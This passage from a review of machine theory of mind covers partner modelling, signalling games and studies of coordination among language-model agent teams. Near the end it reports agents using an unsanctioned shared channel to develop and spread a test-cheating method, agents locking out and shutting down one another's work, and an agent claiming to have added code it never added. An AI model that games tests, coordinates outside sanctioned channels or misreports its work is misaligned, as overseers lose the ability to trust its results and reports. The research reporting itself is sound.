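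A may also be unsure where B is going. Suppose B is equally likely to be going to the loading dock, which is beyond the aisle, or to the charger, which is not. Either way, B is again equally likely to be ignorant or informed, so each row of the table starts with a probability of 0.25.

| B's errand | B's knowledge of the pallet | Chance of turning towards the aisle | Probability after B turns towards it | Probability after B turns away |
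|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dock | Ignorant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Loading dock | Informed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Charger | Ignorant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Charger | Informed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

If B turns towards the aisle, A can be fairly confident that B is going to the dock and doesn't know about the pallet. If B turns away, the probability that it doesn't know falls only to 0.38, compared with 0.18 when A knew that B was going to the dock. B may have turned away because it knows about the pallet or because it needs charging. Bennett raised the same difficulty about Sarah.

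A can decide whether to warn B more easily than it can work out what B knows. B needs the warning only if it doesn't know about the pallet and is going to the dock, and the probability of that drops from 0.25 to 0.07 when B turns away. A can then stay silent with some confidence while having little idea whether B knows. An experimenter would be wrong to take that silence as a sign that A had attributed knowledge to B.

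Unlike a factive model, a Bayesian one can represent false beliefs. For example, A can include the possibility that B's map wrongly shows the pallet in aisle four. But the number of possibilities grows fast. Suppose ten objects can each be in any of twenty places, and B may also have no idea where an object is. A registration model needs ten entries, while a model with a separate probability for every combination would need 21<sup>10</sup>, or about 17 trillion, before considering B's goals. Designers therefore have to simplify, for example by treating the objects as independent.

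The conclusions also depend on the numbers A assumes. If an informed B would turn towards the aisle 40% of the time, the first calculation gives 0.67 instead of 0.89. If B turns because a wheel is jammed and A has never considered that possibility, A will mistake a mechanical fault for ignorance. A also can't learn from the turn until B makes it, which may leave little time for a warning.

### How shared goals make short messages clearer

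A receiver can use the same kind of inference to interpret a message. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates a signaller and a receiver on a grid of coloured shapes. Only the signaller knows which shape is the target. The signaller can walk to the target itself, give up, or send a message that names one colour or one shape. Both agents gain 8 points if either reaches the target, and both lose 1 for every step either takes. Sending a message loses no points.

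Suppose there are two green shapes. One is two steps from the signaller and six from the receiver, and the other is six steps from the signaller and two from the receiver. The message "green" fits both. But if the target were the shape nearer the signaller, the signaller would have fetched it for a gain of 8 − 2 = 6, rather than asking the receiver to fetch it for a gain of 8 − 6 = 2. The receiver can therefore conclude that the target is the shape nearer to itself.

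Stacy and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in cases where it was best for the receiver to do the walking. With nine shapes on the grid, every message fitted at least two of them. Agents that considered both the wording and who should walk earned 71.5% of what a pair with perfect information could. Agents that reasoned carefully only about the wording earned 3.7%, and those that reasoned carefully only about who should walk earned 19.4%.

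Deeper reasoning about each other helped, but less than taking the shared goal into account. With six shapes, the simplest pair that considered both wording and work earned 77.7% of the maximum in one layout and 64.0% in another. The deepest reasoners that considered only wording earned 50.0% and 44.5%. The worst pairing combined a signaller that expected deep reasoning with a receiver that took messages literally.

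The agents that did best modelled a single joint mind, made up of what both partners publicly share, instead of modelling each other separately. This works only if the partners share a goal and each knows what the other can do. If A's motor has failed, A may say "green" to mean the shape right beside it, and B will go to the wrong shape unless it knows about the failure. Toddlers also take a partner's abilities into account. In an experiment that Stacy and colleagues describe, an adult asked for an object when one was near her and another was further away, both at the same distance from the child. Children fetched the far one more often when her hands were free, as if reasoning that she could have reached the near one herself.

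### Models of models in the Tacit Communication Game

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij use simulations to show what each extra layer of modelling contributes. In the Tacit Communication Game, the sender's path across a three-by-three board of tiles must end at the sender's own goal and also show the receiver where to go. A receiver that goes to the wrong tile does not find out which tile was correct.

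This lack of feedback makes it hard for two zero-order agents to agree on what a message means. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly goes to tile 6. The sender expects the same response to this path next time, while the receiver concludes that the path means any tile but 6. Learning from the mistake therefore makes them disagree more. They fail about 13 times for each arrangement of goals before they agree on a message for it, which is worse than guessing.

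A first-order receiver avoids the trap. It puts itself in the sender's position and realises that the sender now expects that path to produce a move to tile 6, so it goes there the next time it sees the path. A mistake thus adds the same new entry to both players' code. The receiver can also interpret an unfamiliar path by ruling out every goal for which the pair already has a message.

The table gives the average number of failed rounds before a pair could communicate every goal. De Weerd and colleagues ran the simulations with two kinds of sender. One preferred short paths, while the other preferred short paths that crossed the receiver's goal, as people tend to do.

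| Sender | Receiver | Failures with short paths | Failures with paths that cross the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order | Zero-order | 771.3 | 776.4 |
| Zero-order | First-order | 49.4 | 6.8 |
| Zero-order | Second-order | 290.3 | 108.9 |
| First-order | Zero-order | 220.6 | 224.8 |
| First-order | First-order | 139.1 | 84.6 |
| First-order | Second-order | 107.5 | 12.9 |
| Second-order | Zero-order | 258.3 | 249.2 |
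| Second-order | First-order | 51.6 | 0.0 |
| Second-order | Second-order | 144.2 | 0.0 |

With short paths, the best pair has a zero-order sender, which doesn't model its partner. A first-order sender makes things worse for a first-order receiver, because each wrongly assumes the other is zero-order. The "two-step" modellers of Lőrincz and colleagues failed in a similar way. The sender and receiver track how well each order has predicted their partner and can fall back on a lower one, but they need failures to learn from.

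A second-order sender is useful when it must choose between paths that cross the receiver's goal. *Tacit Communication Game*, an online demonstration of the agents, gives an example in which both tokens start in the centre, and the sender must finish in the top left corner and direct the receiver to the bottom left. The sender could go left, down, up and up, or down, left, up and up. Both paths have the same length and cross the receiver's goal. The first also crosses the middle tile on the left, but the receiver can rule that tile out because a sender indicating it would have gone left and up. The second also crosses the middle tile at the bottom, which the receiver can't rule out in the same way because no shorter path would have crossed it. A second-order sender works this out and chooses the first path. Second-order senders never failed with a first-order or second-order receiver, even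 with messages the pair had never used.

Pairs of people also did well at this game, succeeding in over 95% of rounds when both players had tokens of the same shape. Their success may come as much from predictable habits as from deep reasoning, since the second-order sender could avoid failures only with both.

The sender in this game never has a reason to stay silent, but the same mechanism matters when silence conveys information. In the warehouse, the recursive estimator predicts that B will take A's silence to mean the aisle is clear, much as the second-order sender predicts how the receiver will interpret its path. If B doesn't interpret silence at all, the extra layer of modelling only adds possible sources of error for A.

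*Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) reports later simulations that tested when modelling others helps. The agents traded coloured chips to reach goals on a board. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, theory of mind brought little benefit, since an agent could learn from experience which offers succeed. When all three changed every game, past offers were a poor guide and theory of mind helped much more. A robot may therefore gain little from modelling others on a fixed route in one building, but a great deal in an unfamiliar building.

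### Partner models that networks learn

Programmers wrote the partner models for the agents above. Other researchers have tried to get neural networks to learn such models. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the behaviour of many simulated agents, so that it could predict what a new agent would do after observing it briefly. The network observed the whole scene and did not have to act on its predictions.

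Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network that had to act. They based their task on experiments with chimpanzees competing for food. A learner moves around a grid that contains one piece of food and a dominant agent. It earns 1,000 points for taking the food if the dominant agent cannot see it, and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can. To choose well, the learner has to combine the dominant agent's position, the direction it is facing and the position of the food.

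The best learners took the food in 93.4% of the cases where they should have and avoided it in 99.3% of the cases where they should not have. Most of their mistakes were overly cautious. These learners saw the grid from their own position and moved relative to the direction they were facing. Learners that used a fixed map for both seeing and moving took the safe food only 32.6% of the time. But when Labash and colleagues trained a network only to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food, it learned faster from the map, so the difficulty lay in turning that judgment into movement.

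Labash and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could detect, from the network's activity, whether the dominant agent saw the food. It did so reliably for three of the four kinds of learner, and worked best on the later layers. The network had therefore computed one fact about the other agent's view. But the dominant agent never acted in this task, so the learner had no behaviour to predict and used the fact only to decide whether to approach the food. Labash and colleagues called the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because the learners needed thousands of practice rounds on a task that children and chimpanzees solve without training.

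*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, by Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), is closer to timely communication. In its environment, SymmToM, three or four agents move around a grid, each starting with some pieces of information. Each turn, an agent can speak one piece it knows, and only agents on neighbouring squares hear it. An agent earns points for hearing something new and for telling others something new to them. Once it has every piece, it can go to its own "recharge base" for a large reward, but it then forgets everything it learned from others. Agents can see who is near whom even when they can't hear what is said, so they have to work out who knows what, and when that has changed.

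Sclar and colleagues built agents with an explicit table of which agent knows which piece, in effect many copies of Galati and Brennan's flag. With four agents and twelve pieces, the table has 48 entries. An agent updates the table from what it says, what it hears, and which agents it sees using their bases. Conversations out of earshot are harder to track. One version assumed that they passed on nothing, and another assumed that speakers chose the piece that the fewest listeners knew. A third learned to estimate what had been said, but did no better than the others and sometimes did much worse.

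The best of these agents earned 42% more on average than agents with a general-purpose memory. When agents with a general-purpose memory messaged their neighbours, they said nothing new to any of them 64% more often than agents that could read everyone's true knowledge. The first two versions with a table did so about as rarely as the agents with full access. The table thus seems to have helped agents avoid redundant messages, which timely communication requires. But part of the higher score must come from the table also tracking what the agent itself knows. Agents without a table went to their base too early more often, and an agent can avoid that mistake without modelling anyone else.

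The 2022 comparison with the best possible play is harder to interpret. Agents that could read everyone's true knowledge earned 127% more than agents with no memory, and the agents with tables did not match them. But when there were more pieces than agents, a simple hand-written routine beat the agents that had this information by 92% on average. Its agents gathered in the middle of the grid, took turns saying everything they knew, and left for their bases when they had every piece. The agents with perfect information about their partners had not learned to make full use of it, so a poor score in SymmToM can come from poor planning as well as from a poor partner model.

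Explicit records were useful here because the agents had no summary of what the others had heard, such as the central broadcast in Rezazadeh and colleagues' simulated rescue missions. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) still counts SymmToM among the most interesting approaches. It mentions SymmToM alongside an experiment in which language model agents playing a cooperative text game showed signs of higher-order theory of mind, although they had no built-in table of their partners' knowledge.

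## Language model agents working in teams

Most of the agents described so far either had to learn what their signals meant or received a code from a programmer. Agents built on large language models can already use language well, so they can write a clear warning and explain what it implies. If they still cooperate badly, it is probably because they say the wrong things, speak at the wrong time or lose track of what their partner is doing.

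### When an agent can read a message

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and produces a continuation. Programmers turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The loop puts the task and a record of events so far into the prompt, gets one action from the model, carries it out, adds the result to the record and repeats. An action might be editing a file, running a test or sending a message.

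An agent sees a new message only when the loop builds its next prompt. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) connected pairs of coding agents in this way. The agents did not wait for each other, so one could take several steps while the other ran a slow test. If agent A renames a function and tells agent B while B is writing code that uses the old name, B will finish writing before it reads the message. For the message to arrive in time, A has to announce the change before making it.

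Sending a message also took up a step that the agent could have used for its own work. Each agent could take at most 100 actions, and agents used as many as 20% of their steps on messages. A message therefore carries a penalty like the one in the estimator's calculation, even when there is no penalty for transmitting it.

### A written record of the partner's beliefs

The prompt is also a convenient place for a partner model. *MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) adds one to agents that play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools. It builds on Voyager, an agent that writes short programs to carry out tasks and keeps those that work. A MindForge agent also makes separate calls to its language model to write down its beliefs about its surroundings, task, conversations and partner.

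The partner's entry follows a template that links what the partner perceives, believes and wants to what it will do. After the agents chat, another call to the model updates the entry from the conversation. In the warehouse, robot B might write that it is taking aisle three to the dock because the aisle was clear this morning. Robot A could then record that B saw a clear aisle, believes it is still clear, wants to reach the dock and will drive in. Unlike a flag, this record can represent a false belief. But it depends heavily on what B mentions, whereas a registration depends on what A has watched B encounter.

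A MindForge agent's model of its partner has more influence on what it says than on when it starts a conversation. The agent asks for help after it fails a task, a fixed trigger that depends only on its own result. The model then helps it ask a more useful question, or helps an expert partner work out what a novice has misunderstood.

Lică and colleagues tested MindForge agents that used open-weight models, which anyone can download. With GPT-4 as an instructor, these agents reached three times as many milestones as Voyager agents that also used open-weight models, and collected 2.3 times as many different items. These gains can't be attributed to GPT-4 alone, because MindForge also added conversation and new kinds of memory. In another test, two weak agents talked to each other for seven turns after one opening round with GPT-4, and their success rate rose from 62% to 79%.

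### Cooking with a person

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied communication and theory of mind separately. They asked 68 people to make burgers with a language model agent in a task based on Overcooked, a video game in which cooks depend on each other's work. Every participant worked with two versions of the agent, one with a theory-of-mind component and one without. The component inferred what the person was thinking from their past actions and messages, and the agent adjusted its behaviour accordingly. The researchers also divided participants among four communication conditions, ranging from no messages to messages in both directions.

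Teams performed worst when both partners could send messages. Most participants felt that messaging added to their workload, and they tended to overlook messages while cooking. The theory-of-mind component did not significantly affect team performance, but it helped people understand the agent and feel understood by it. People based these impressions more on the agent's actions than on its messages.

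The two cooks could see each other, so a message often added little, much as Tambe's pilots did not need to announce a waypoint in clear weather. The study therefore gives a good reason to keep quiet when a partner is busy and can see what is happening, but it applies much less to partners who cannot see each other, because a missing message can then do more damage.

### Pairs of coding agents

CooperBench is a benchmark of 652 programming tasks, each with two features that are compatible but usually require changes to the same parts of a program. For example, one feature might change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup to the same step. Each of two agents sees only its own feature, edits its own copy of the code, and cannot see the other's work. Afterwards, the evaluation software merges the copies and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, Khatua and colleagues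 also gave both features to a single agent.

Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, so dividing the work doesn't have to cause failure. Even when each agent could implement its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

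Preventing the agents from sending messages made no significant difference to their success. Messages did reduce merge conflicts, which occur when two agents make incompatible changes to the same lines. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. An early plan reaches the partner before the partner has written anything it would have to undo. The link between early plans and fewer conflicts is only a correlation, but it was significant at seven of the eight levels of difficulty.

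Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts (32.6 times on average) than in runs with them (22.5). But agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one case, two agents settled exactly where each would make changes but never discussed which values their code should use, and the task failed.

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs to work out what had gone wrong.

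| Main cause | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent says where it will add a list of filters, and its partner carries on as if that code will not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises to add a check and later reports that it has done so, but the merged code does not contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

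The most common problem was that the receiver did not act on the sender's explanation of its plan, even though the explanation was clear, arrived on time, and was in the receiver's prompt. In the terms used earlier, the receiver failed to respond to meaning. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent warning its partner that adding both a section header and some of the first agent's code would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both. It repeated the details of the warning while doing what the warning was meant to prevent, so a fluent reply is poor evidence that an agent has understood its partner's concern.

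Khatua and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a reliable representation of what the partner had changed. They also suggested another explanation, that training teaches models to distrust claims they cannot check. Each agent had only its own copy of the code, so it could not confirm that its partner had written what it promised. An agent might therefore represent its partner's plan accurately but not rely on it. It would then behave like an agent with no model of the plan, so these failures do not show which explanation is correct.

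Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with teamwork. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and judged 183 of its 652 tasks faulty. In one, the instructions called a parameter "compress" but the test expected "compression". Pairs of GPT-5.5 agents later failed 323 of the benchmark's tasks, including 131 that the audit rejected. Anyone who looks for signs of poor coordination in failed runs could easily misinterpret such cases.

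The faults barely affect the comparison between pairs and single agents, because single GPT-5.5 agents failed 132 of the same 183 tasks. On the 469 remaining tasks, single agents succeeded 66% of the time and pairs 59%. If more than a quarter of the tasks had unfair tests, as the audit reported, people could hardly have solved nine out of ten unless they worked mainly on sound tasks or were good at guessing the unstated requirements.

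### Access to the partner's work

The gap between GPT-5.5 pairs and single agents was much smaller than the one Khatua and colleagues first found, but a better model was probably not the main reason. In the rerun on the whole benchmark, published on the project's website in May 2026 (CooperBench, 2026), the paired agents also had a shared Git repository, where each could fetch the other's code. A smaller comparison on about 50 tasks included pairs without a shared repository (CooperBench, 2026).

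| GPT-5.5 setting | Success on the whole benchmark | Success on about 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 56% | 51% |
| Pair with separate copies | not tested | 27% |
| Pair with a shared repository | 51% | 56% |
| Pair with a leader, a shared task list and shared notes | 61% | 62% |
| The same team without formal commands for requests | 62% | 70% |

Without shared code, GPT-5.5 pairs still succeeded only about half as often as single agents. Access to a shared repository doubled the pairs' success rate on the smaller set. The project's researchers estimate an uncertainty of about seven percentage points in these small comparisons, so the evidence that a repository helps pairs is much stronger than the evidence that pairs with a repository differ from single agents. The benefit also depends on the agent program used to run the model. With a different program, pairs that shared a repository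 succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 56% for single agents.

An agent that can fetch its partner's code doesn't have to infer what the partner has written or decide whether to trust the partner's account of it. The repository plays a role similar to the central broadcast in Rezazadeh and colleagues' rescue missions. Sharing a repository can also lead agents to follow each other too closely. In about a third of the pairs with a shared repository on the whole benchmark, both agents submitted identical code, and sometimes that code had lost one of the two features.

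Shared written records also helped the teams with leaders. In tests on about 50 tasks, the full team succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 42% without its task list and 33% without its shared notes. Removing the formal commands for making and answering requests did no harm. The leader also helped by combining both agents' changes into one program, often working for another two minutes after its partner had finished. Part of the team's advantage therefore came from making one agent responsible for the final result, rather than from knowing more about a partner.

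One version of the team software inserted the full task list into an agent's prompt before every step, about 17 times per agent, even when nothing had changed. The researchers then changed it to insert the list only when it differed from the last copy. This avoids redundant messages using only a record of what the software last sent. The old version succeeded on 50% and 58% of tasks in two runs, and the new one on 60% and 56%, so any improvement was too small to establish.

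Du and colleagues tried to prevent broken commitments by turning agreements into rules that software enforces. In their system, Relic, agents can propose a rule after repeatedly running into the same problem. A rule might require a review and up-to-date tests before anyone merges a change to code that others depend on. If the team adopts the rule, the software assigns the review to an agent and can block the change until the review is complete. The rule remains in force when a new agent takes over with no memory of the original agreement.

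One experiment tested new teams of agents with and without rules inherited from earlier teams. The software they wrote behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases with no inherited rules, 34.6% with rules the agents could only read, and 41.2% with rules that were also enforced by software. In a test using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks, a single agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair using Relic on 28. Relic therefore made up for the pair's poor coordination, but gave it a lead of only two tasks over the single agent. Like the duty to report in theories of teamwork, a rule that forces an agent to request a review can produce timely communication without the agent working out who needs to know about a change.

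Each agent in a larger team has more partners to keep track of. On 46 CooperBench tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The decline was much smaller in *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests how simulated agents plan physical tasks together. Average success there fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 remained comparatively stable. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the later result is a reason to doubt that larger teams always do much worse. Coordination in CoCoBench improved when a central policy combined the information from all the agents.

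### Asking agents to consider one another

An easier way to encourage partner modelling is to ask for it in the prompt. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a game in which agents could not send messages. Each of ten agents chose a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know how many others were playing or what numbers the others had chosen.

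Agents that all think alike do badly at this game. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 43. If all ten guess 4, the total is too low, and if all ten then guess 5, it is too high. They can go back and forth indefinitely. To win, they have to take different roles, for example with seven guessing 4 and three guessing 5.

Riedl compared three sets of instructions, with 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents for each. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with details such as an occupation and personality traits. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might do and how its own actions might affect the group.

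With the third set of instructions, agents more often developed distinct, stable roles. Their current guesses also helped predict the group's next error, which was not generally true of the other groups. But the proportion of groups that won did not differ significantly between the three sets. A further analysis suggested that the instruction might improve success indirectly by making the agents' contributions more complementary, but this effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

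An agent that received only group feedback could not learn what any particular partner believed. At most, it could anticipate how the others would react as a group. Riedl found that three agents together predicted little more than the best pair among them, and suggested that each agent was responding to the group total instead of forming ties with particular partners. The instruction clearly changed how the agents coordinated, but this is weak evidence that they modelled individual minds.

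Riedl also found that thinking about others could hinder agents. Some agents using Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to reconcile their own search strategy with the group's feedback. Some of these loops involved agents trying to model one another. An agent stuck in such a loop cannot fall back on a simpler model, as the deeper reasoners in the Tacit Communication Game could.

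### Larger groups and unshared facts

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured coordination in groups of 10 to 80 agents. The agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. The researchers tracked what fraction of their proposed changes the agents merged into the main program. They also measured code sharing, or how much of the code in the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

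In the groups of 80, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few of them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each kept to its own files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on the same files as others. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they avoid the need to coordinate. The games were poor whichever model the agents used, so the results are more informative about how the agents organised their work than about the quality of what they produced.

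Agents built on the same model have similar ideas, but they do not automatically allow for this. When 30 agents started an early version of the game project at the same time, 18 of them gave their separate branches of the code the same name. Such agents should in principle find each other easy to predict, because each could ask what it would do in the other's place, which Premack and Woodruff called empathy. An agent that had done this could have chosen a less obvious name.

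Anthropic also tested whether agents would share facts that their partners lacked. Groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that favoured the right one. For example, all four might know the same two good things about one candidate, while each knew a different good thing about the other. They could see that the second candidate was better only if they combined what they knew.

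Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right, so the difficulty was in the discussion. Because the models differed so much, it would be risky to treat the earlier failures as a general limit of language model agents.

Agents could still succeed here without considering what their partners didn't know. An agent that began by listing everything it knew would give its partners the missing facts, just as the announcer does. The agents also had to take a new fact seriously when most of the group leaned the other way, so a group could fail even if every agent shared what it knew. The scores do not separate failures to share information from failures to use it.

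An agent may also keep quiet because it has no incentive to help. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents had instructions to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing information neither helped nor harmed the agent that shared it. Several widely used models still withheld information. They understood the task, and performed almost perfectly when software answered requests for information automatically. A small bonus for sending information made them more cooperative. Silence is therefore hard to interpret even when messages carry no penalty, because an agent may know exactly what its partner needs and still not send it.

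In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents misjudged each other's goals. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. When their work clashed, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though each was only following its own instructions. They locked each other out and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work.

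Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. In many of the successful runs, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, explained the problem in messages and asked a human to intervene. Sending a message such as "I was told to use Rust" at the start could have prevented much of the damage. The early hostility also illustrates that attributing goals to others is useful only if the attributions are reasonably accurate.

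Large numbers of agents can help one another without knowing much about each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned shared channel. Within four hours they had developed a method of cheating that worked throughout the test, and they then coordinated research and development over several days. A shared channel makes such cooperation easier because an agent can post a discovery once for others to use when they need it. The poster doesn't have to know who lacks the information, so even very effective cooperation of this kind need not involve attributing ignorance to others.

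### Keeping track of beliefs that change

An agent that works with a partner for hours has to keep track of changes in what the partner believes. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether language models could do this in written conversations. In one example, a customer, Alex, thinks a restaurant takes same-day bookings, and then learns that it requires a day's notice. The researchers asked models what Alex believed before and after the correction, and when the belief changed.

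The six models identified the current belief much more accurately than the earlier one. The 5,794 multiple-choice questions also covered false beliefs and beliefs about beliefs. Overall accuracy ranged from 35.7% to 63.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3, were all small or fairly old by the time of the study, so these scores do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

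The text given to the models still contained the earlier belief. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recent information interfered with retrieving it, as happens in human memory. This would also make success on the easier questions less impressive, because a model could often identify Alex's current belief by picking the latest relevant statement, without tracking how Alex's view had developed. Researchers disagree about how much such tests reveal about theory of mind.

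For a simple warning, A usually needs to know only what B currently believes, but B's earlier beliefs can still matter because B may have acted on them. Suppose B told a third robot, C, at nine o'clock that the aisle was clear, then discovered the pallet at ten. If A keeps a record of only B's latest belief, it may conclude that nobody needs a warning, while C is still driving towards the aisle because of what B said.

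## Competing standards for saying that an agent has a theory of mind

Two researchers could agree on every message robot A sends and every line of its program, and still disagree about whether it has a theory of mind. One may require only that A behave like an agent that thinks about its partner. The other may want to know what A stores about robot B, how A works it out, or whether a robot can think at all.

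### Interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose comments on Sarah helped to inspire the false-belief test, defended the most permissive standard. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) discusses systems, such as chess computers, whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. A chess computer's opponent could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and then look for its best move. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. He held that a system has beliefs as long as this strategy predicts its behaviour well and reliably. By this standard, A has a theory of mind if people can predict it well by assuming that it has beliefs about what B knows and wants.

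Dennett argued in *True Believers* that the stance is more than a useful fiction because it reveals real patterns. He imagined a Martian who can calculate every physical event on Earth but has no idea that people have beliefs. A woman answers the phone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only through an enormous calculation, and it won't see that the car would still have arrived if the husband had taken a different road. Similarly, B could learn about the pallet by driving past it, by hearing A's warning or by hearing from a third robot. These events have little in common physically. If A stays silent after each of them, the simplest description is that A stays silent when it thinks B knows.

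A standard this generous may admit almost anything. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, which closes a switch because it "perceives" that the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and "thinks" the switch will help. By the same reasoning, a photocell that triggers A's radio could have beliefs about B's ignorance. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a "unity condition" to exclude such cases. One mechanical explanation covers every occasion on which a thermostat closes its switch, so talk of beliefs adds nothing. But an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that unites just those episodes, whereas ascribing a desire for food does. The photocell fails this condition because a single mechanism explains all its warnings.

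### Function

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) also judge agents by what they do, but require success with an actual partner. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. They measure the literal kind by the distance between a partner's predicted and actual actions, and the functional kind by regret, which is the reward an agent would have earned by responding to its partner as well as possible, minus the reward it did earn.

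In one test, language models played Rock, Paper, Scissors for 100 rounds against a partner that always played the same move. A win added 1 point and a loss subtracted 1, so an agent that chose at random would have an average regret of 1 per round. The table compares four players, including a simple program that learns by counting.

| Player | Correct predictions of the partner's move | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
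|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted its partner's next move correctly but did not seem to use the prediction when choosing its own. The DeepSeek model, which was trained in reasoning, won nearly every round although it predicted its partner poorly when asked. In the same game against partners that responded to its moves, however, its regret rose to 0.906. Even when Llama 3 70B was told its partner's next move in advance, its regret was still 0.238, almost three times that of the counting program.

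All these models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The scores do establish that a model can be good at prediction but poor at adaptation, or the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". *DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to written dialogues by separating retrospective tasks from prospective ones, although forecasting a conversation is quite different from taking part in one.

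Riemer and colleagues argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, not by the method. An agent can respond perfectly to its partner without an explicit model of that partner, and they think it makes no practical difference whether such a model exists. The counting program is a problem for this view. It did very well, but it would do just as well against a machine that dispensed cards marked "Rock", so low regret need not have anything to do with minds.

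Riemer and colleagues accept part of this, since they use "theory of mind" as an idiom for a kind of behaviour. They also propose choosing tasks that demand adaptation by calculating the average regret when the best response to one partner is used with another partner drawn at random. In the warehouse, suppose half of all partners need a warning, which saves them 60 seconds, and every message takes 5 seconds. Warning a partner that already knows has a regret of 5 seconds, and staying silent with one that doesn't has a regret of 55. The four possible pairings of partners are equally likely, and in two of them the response is right, so the average regret is (0 + 0 + 5 + 55) / 4 = 15 seconds. If every partner needed a warning, the average regret would be zero, and the task would not test adaptation. But the measure covers any difference between partners, so a task in which they differed only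 in wheel width could also score highly.

Gurney and colleagues would go further, suggesting that a robust artificial social intelligence would need spontaneous theory of mind as well as the kind that needs a cue to activate it. People engage in spontaneous theory of mind without intending to, as when a shopper wonders why the person ahead is buying a cake. Nobody has to ask A what B knows, but if A estimates this only when it sees a blocked aisle, it still relies on a cue that its programmers chose.

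### Representation

Someone unconvinced by the counting program may require that the agent have internal states that represent its partner's mental states, and that it keep these separate from its own. *How Do Mindreaders Model Minds?* (Butterfill, 2015) compares identifying mental states to identifying physical ones. Both require a model, and for both there is more than one to choose from. Calling an agent a mindreader therefore does not specify whether its model of minds uses registrations, full beliefs or something else.

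A process can depend on a mental state without representing it. In *The Myth of Mindreading* (2022), Butterfill says that a process "tracks" an attribute when the way it unfolds depends on that attribute, and not by accident. In this sense the photocell rule can track B's ignorance, though it uses that ignorance only to trigger the radio.

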